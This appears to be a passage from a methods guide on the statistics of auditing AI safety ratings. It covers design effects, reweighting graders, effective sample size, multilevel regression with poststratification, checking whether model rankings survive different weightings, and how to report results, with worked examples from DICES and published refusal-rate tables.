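These numbers assume that each rating comes from a different person. People who are strict about one answer tend to be strict about others, so a second rating from the same person adds less information. If each person gives $m$ ratings and the correlation between one person's ratings is $\rho$, the number of ratings needed grows by this factor:

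$$D = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

With 50 ratings per person and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45. Detecting the larger difference then takes about 1,660 ratings per group instead of 480, which requires 34 people. Detecting the smaller one takes about 14,700 instead of 4,250, which requires 294 people. At the $22.50 per person that Rastogi and colleagues paid for about 50 ratings, each group would cost roughly $770 for the larger difference and $6,600 for the smaller one.

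The 36,400 ratings in the American part of DICES come from only 104 people, who each rated 350 conversations. If the correlation between ratings by the same person were 0.1, the 36,400 ratings would be equivalent to about 1,000 independent ones. The 8,050 ratings from the 23 Black graders would be equivalent to about 220, less than half the number needed to distinguish 41% from 50%. Doubling the number of conversations would raise this only to about 227, so an auditor who wants more precision about a group should recruit more of its members.

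More graders can't make up for too few prompts. If a thousand people judge one answer, you can learn what the public thinks of that answer, but very little about the chatbot's other answers.

### Reweighting

Reweighting counts some graders more and others less so that their mix matches the target population. Each grader's weight is their group's share of the target population divided by that group's share of the grader pool.

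| Group | Graders | Share of pool | Share of students | Weight | Flag the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80 | 80% | 50% | 0.625 | 30% |
| Minority | 20 | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 70% |

The raw rate was 38%. The weighted rate is $0.5 \times 30\% + 0.5 \times 70\% = 50\%$.

The correction costs precision, because half of the result now depends on 20 people. The effective sample size measures this loss. If $w_i$ is the weight of grader $i$, it is:

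$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{100^2}{80 \times 0.625^2 + 20 \times 2.5^2} = \frac{10{,}000}{156.25} = 64$$

After weighting, the 100 graders are as informative as 64 recruited half from each group. The weighted rate has a margin of error of about 11 points, compared with about 9 for 100 graders recruited in the right proportions. The raw result seemed to support the developer, since even the upper end of its margin of error was below half. The weighted rate could be anywhere from 39% to 61%, so the test no longer shows that most students would accept the answer.

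The loss from weighting can be large even for a carefully designed pool. Only 25 of the 104 graders in DICES are White, because its makers wanted to compare groups of similar size. If the target population were 60% White, weighting to match it would reduce the effective sample size from 104 to 61. The choice of pool should therefore depend on the claim, since a balanced pool is best for comparing groups and a proportional one for estimating an overall rate.

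The PAIR method applies the same weights by copying ratings. In one of its simulated datasets, each tweet had six ratings from one type of person and three from another, although the two types were equally common in the population. Copying each of the three ratings once restored the balance and brought the total to 12. By the formula above, those 12 are equivalent to only 8 independent ratings, so an auditor who treats the copies as new people will report too small a margin of error.

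Models trained on the copied ratings gave better estimates of how many people would find a tweet offensive. The method did not clearly improve results for hate speech, which was rarer, except on tweets the graders disagreed about. The graders' biases were all simulated and depended only on their type, which is close to the best case for weighting.

### Small groups and multilevel regression

Weights become unreliable when an auditor combines traits. Splitting 100 graders by religion, age and gender may leave some groups with only four people, and if one of them changed their mind, the group's rate would move by 25 percentage points.

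Multilevel regression with poststratification, a method that pollsters use to estimate opinion in small areas, deals with this in two stages. The regression first estimates a rate for every group, and pulls the estimates for small groups towards what the rest of the data would predict. A simplified version is:

$$\hat{\theta}_g = \lambda_g\,\bar{y}_g + (1 - \lambda_g)\,\mu, \qquad \lambda_g = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n_g}$$

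Here $\bar{y}_g$ is the rate among the group's own graders, $n_g$ is their number and $\mu$ is the rate predicted from everyone else. $\tau$ is how much the true rates typically differ between groups, and $\sigma^2$ is the variation between individuals within a group.

Suppose three of a group's four graders (75%) flag an answer, while the prediction is 38%. If groups typically differ by 10 points, $\lambda_g$ is about 0.15 and the estimate is 43%. With 100 graders and the same 75%, $\lambda_g$ would be about 0.81 and the estimate 68%. In practice, the prediction also uses the group's traits, so an estimate for older minority women would draw on the results for older people, for that minority and for women.

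Poststratification then multiplies each estimate by the group's share of the target population, $P_g$, and adds up the results:

$$\hat{\theta} = \sum_g P_g\,\hat{\theta}_g$$

Homan and colleagues used the regression stage to study the DICES graders. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) used both stages to rank 28 models. They had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain chat with two models at once and choose the better one, then weighted the results to census figures. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over.

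This is good evidence that the method works on a large scale, but not much evidence about safety. When people compared the models on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the comparisons were ties, compared with 10% when they picked an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest testing these qualities in specially designed scenarios. They work for Prolific, the company that recruited the participants, so they have some commercial interest in showing that demographics matter. Their model also adds up separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, so it can't detect a preference found only in people with a particular combination of these traits, such as young Black conservatives.

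Pulling small groups' estimates towards a prediction makes the overall estimate more stable, but it can hide a real problem. If 75% of the people represented by the four-person group would object, the estimate of 43% is far too low. An auditor should therefore report each group's raw count next to its modeled rate.

### Do the rankings survive?

Buyers often care more about which model is safest than about a model's exact violation rate. An auditor can test whether the ranking depends on the choice of weights by recalculating it under several reasonable sets.

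The refusal rates that Yu and colleagues list for older models provide an example. The table shows failure rates for five of the 20 models, averaged in three ways over self-harm, hate, sexual content and violence. The numbers in brackets are ranks among the five.

| Model | Equal weights | Weighted by WildChat traffic | Half the weight on self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 9.9% (1) | 16.8% (1) | 6.6% (1) |
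| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.4% (2) | 18.5% (2) | 7.7% (2) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14.9% (3) | 28.9% (5) | 10.7% (3) |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.1% (4) | 19.8% (3) | 14.7% (5) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17.9% (5) | 28.6% (4) | 14.5% (4) |

The quickest check is whether one model does better in every category. Sonnet has a lower failure rate than Opus in all four, so no set of weights can put Opus ahead. Sonnet also beats Haiku in all three columns, but Haiku does slightly better on hate and violence, so enough weight on those would put Haiku ahead. The half-point gap between them under equal weights is small enough to be due to chance.

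If changing the category weights can change how the models rank, the auditor should find the weight at which the ranking changes. When the other three categories share the remaining weight equally, Llama overtakes Opus once sexual content has more than 37% of the weight, and in WildChat it has 86%. A developer of a general chatbot with similar traffic should prefer Llama on this measure, while a school that blocks sexual requests by other means should prefer Opus.

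The same test works for groups of users or graders. It's only convincing if the auditor chooses the weights in advance, because trying enough different weights will change almost any close ranking.

### When a group is missing

If the college's graders had included no one from the minority, the weight would have been undefined, because it would be 50% divided by zero. A multilevel model would still give an estimate for the missing group, but $\lambda_g$ would be zero and the estimate would come entirely from other people's ratings. Software may print it in the same table as the estimates for groups that had graders, so the auditor has to mark it clearly.

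The analysis can also leave out groups. Occhipinti and colleagues removed demographic categories with too few people to give stable results. This was reasonable for their purpose, but an audit that does the same should list the groups it dropped, because those are the coverage gaps it was supposed to find.

Simulating the people an evaluation leaves out with a language model is a poor substitute for asking them. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compared the opinions of simulated groups with real survey answers. Two of the five models tested gave answers that were further from the real ones than random guesses.

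The remaining option is to collect new data. For Pluralis, Parrish and colleagues used a commercial supplier and regional research partners to recruit bilingual raters with experience of living in the place concerned. Three raters judged the safety of each answer by local law and social conditions. This is a good model for an audit, but the numbers were small, with nine Malay speakers and six Tamil speakers in the Singapore pool. If the correlation between one person's ratings is 0.1, nine people give no more information than 90 independent ratings, however many answers they judge.

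Adding graders from an omitted group isn't enough if the prompts also omit that group's risks. If minority students grade a thousand answers about bank fraud, the college still won't learn how the chatbot discusses their religion.

### Equal averages can hide harm

An auditor should compare which answers each group flags, as well as how many. Two groups could each flag 30 of 100 answers without flagging any of the same ones, and an auditor who compared only the averages would report no difference.

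Averages can also hide unequal harm to users. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of the prompts from each of two groups. The failures might be scattered at random in one group, while in the other they all affect the 1% of people who mention taking a particular medicine and get a dangerous answer every time. Comparing the groups' overall failure rates would not reveal this, but reading the failures and sorting them by subject might, if the prompts mention the medicine.

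### Reporting the audit

The audit report should give the raw and weighted rates, the number of people and ratings in each group, the effective sample size, and every set of weights the auditor tried. It should also explain who chose the groups and why. The evaluation's makers can then add the results to their one-page statement of the reference population.

For the college, the auditor would report that 38% of graders flagged the answer and that the estimate for students is 50%, give or take 11 points. Recruiting about 320 graders, half from each group, would reduce the margin of error to about 5 points. If the new estimate is still close to 50%, the developer should stop claiming that most students would find the answer acceptable, and tell the college how much the two groups disagree.
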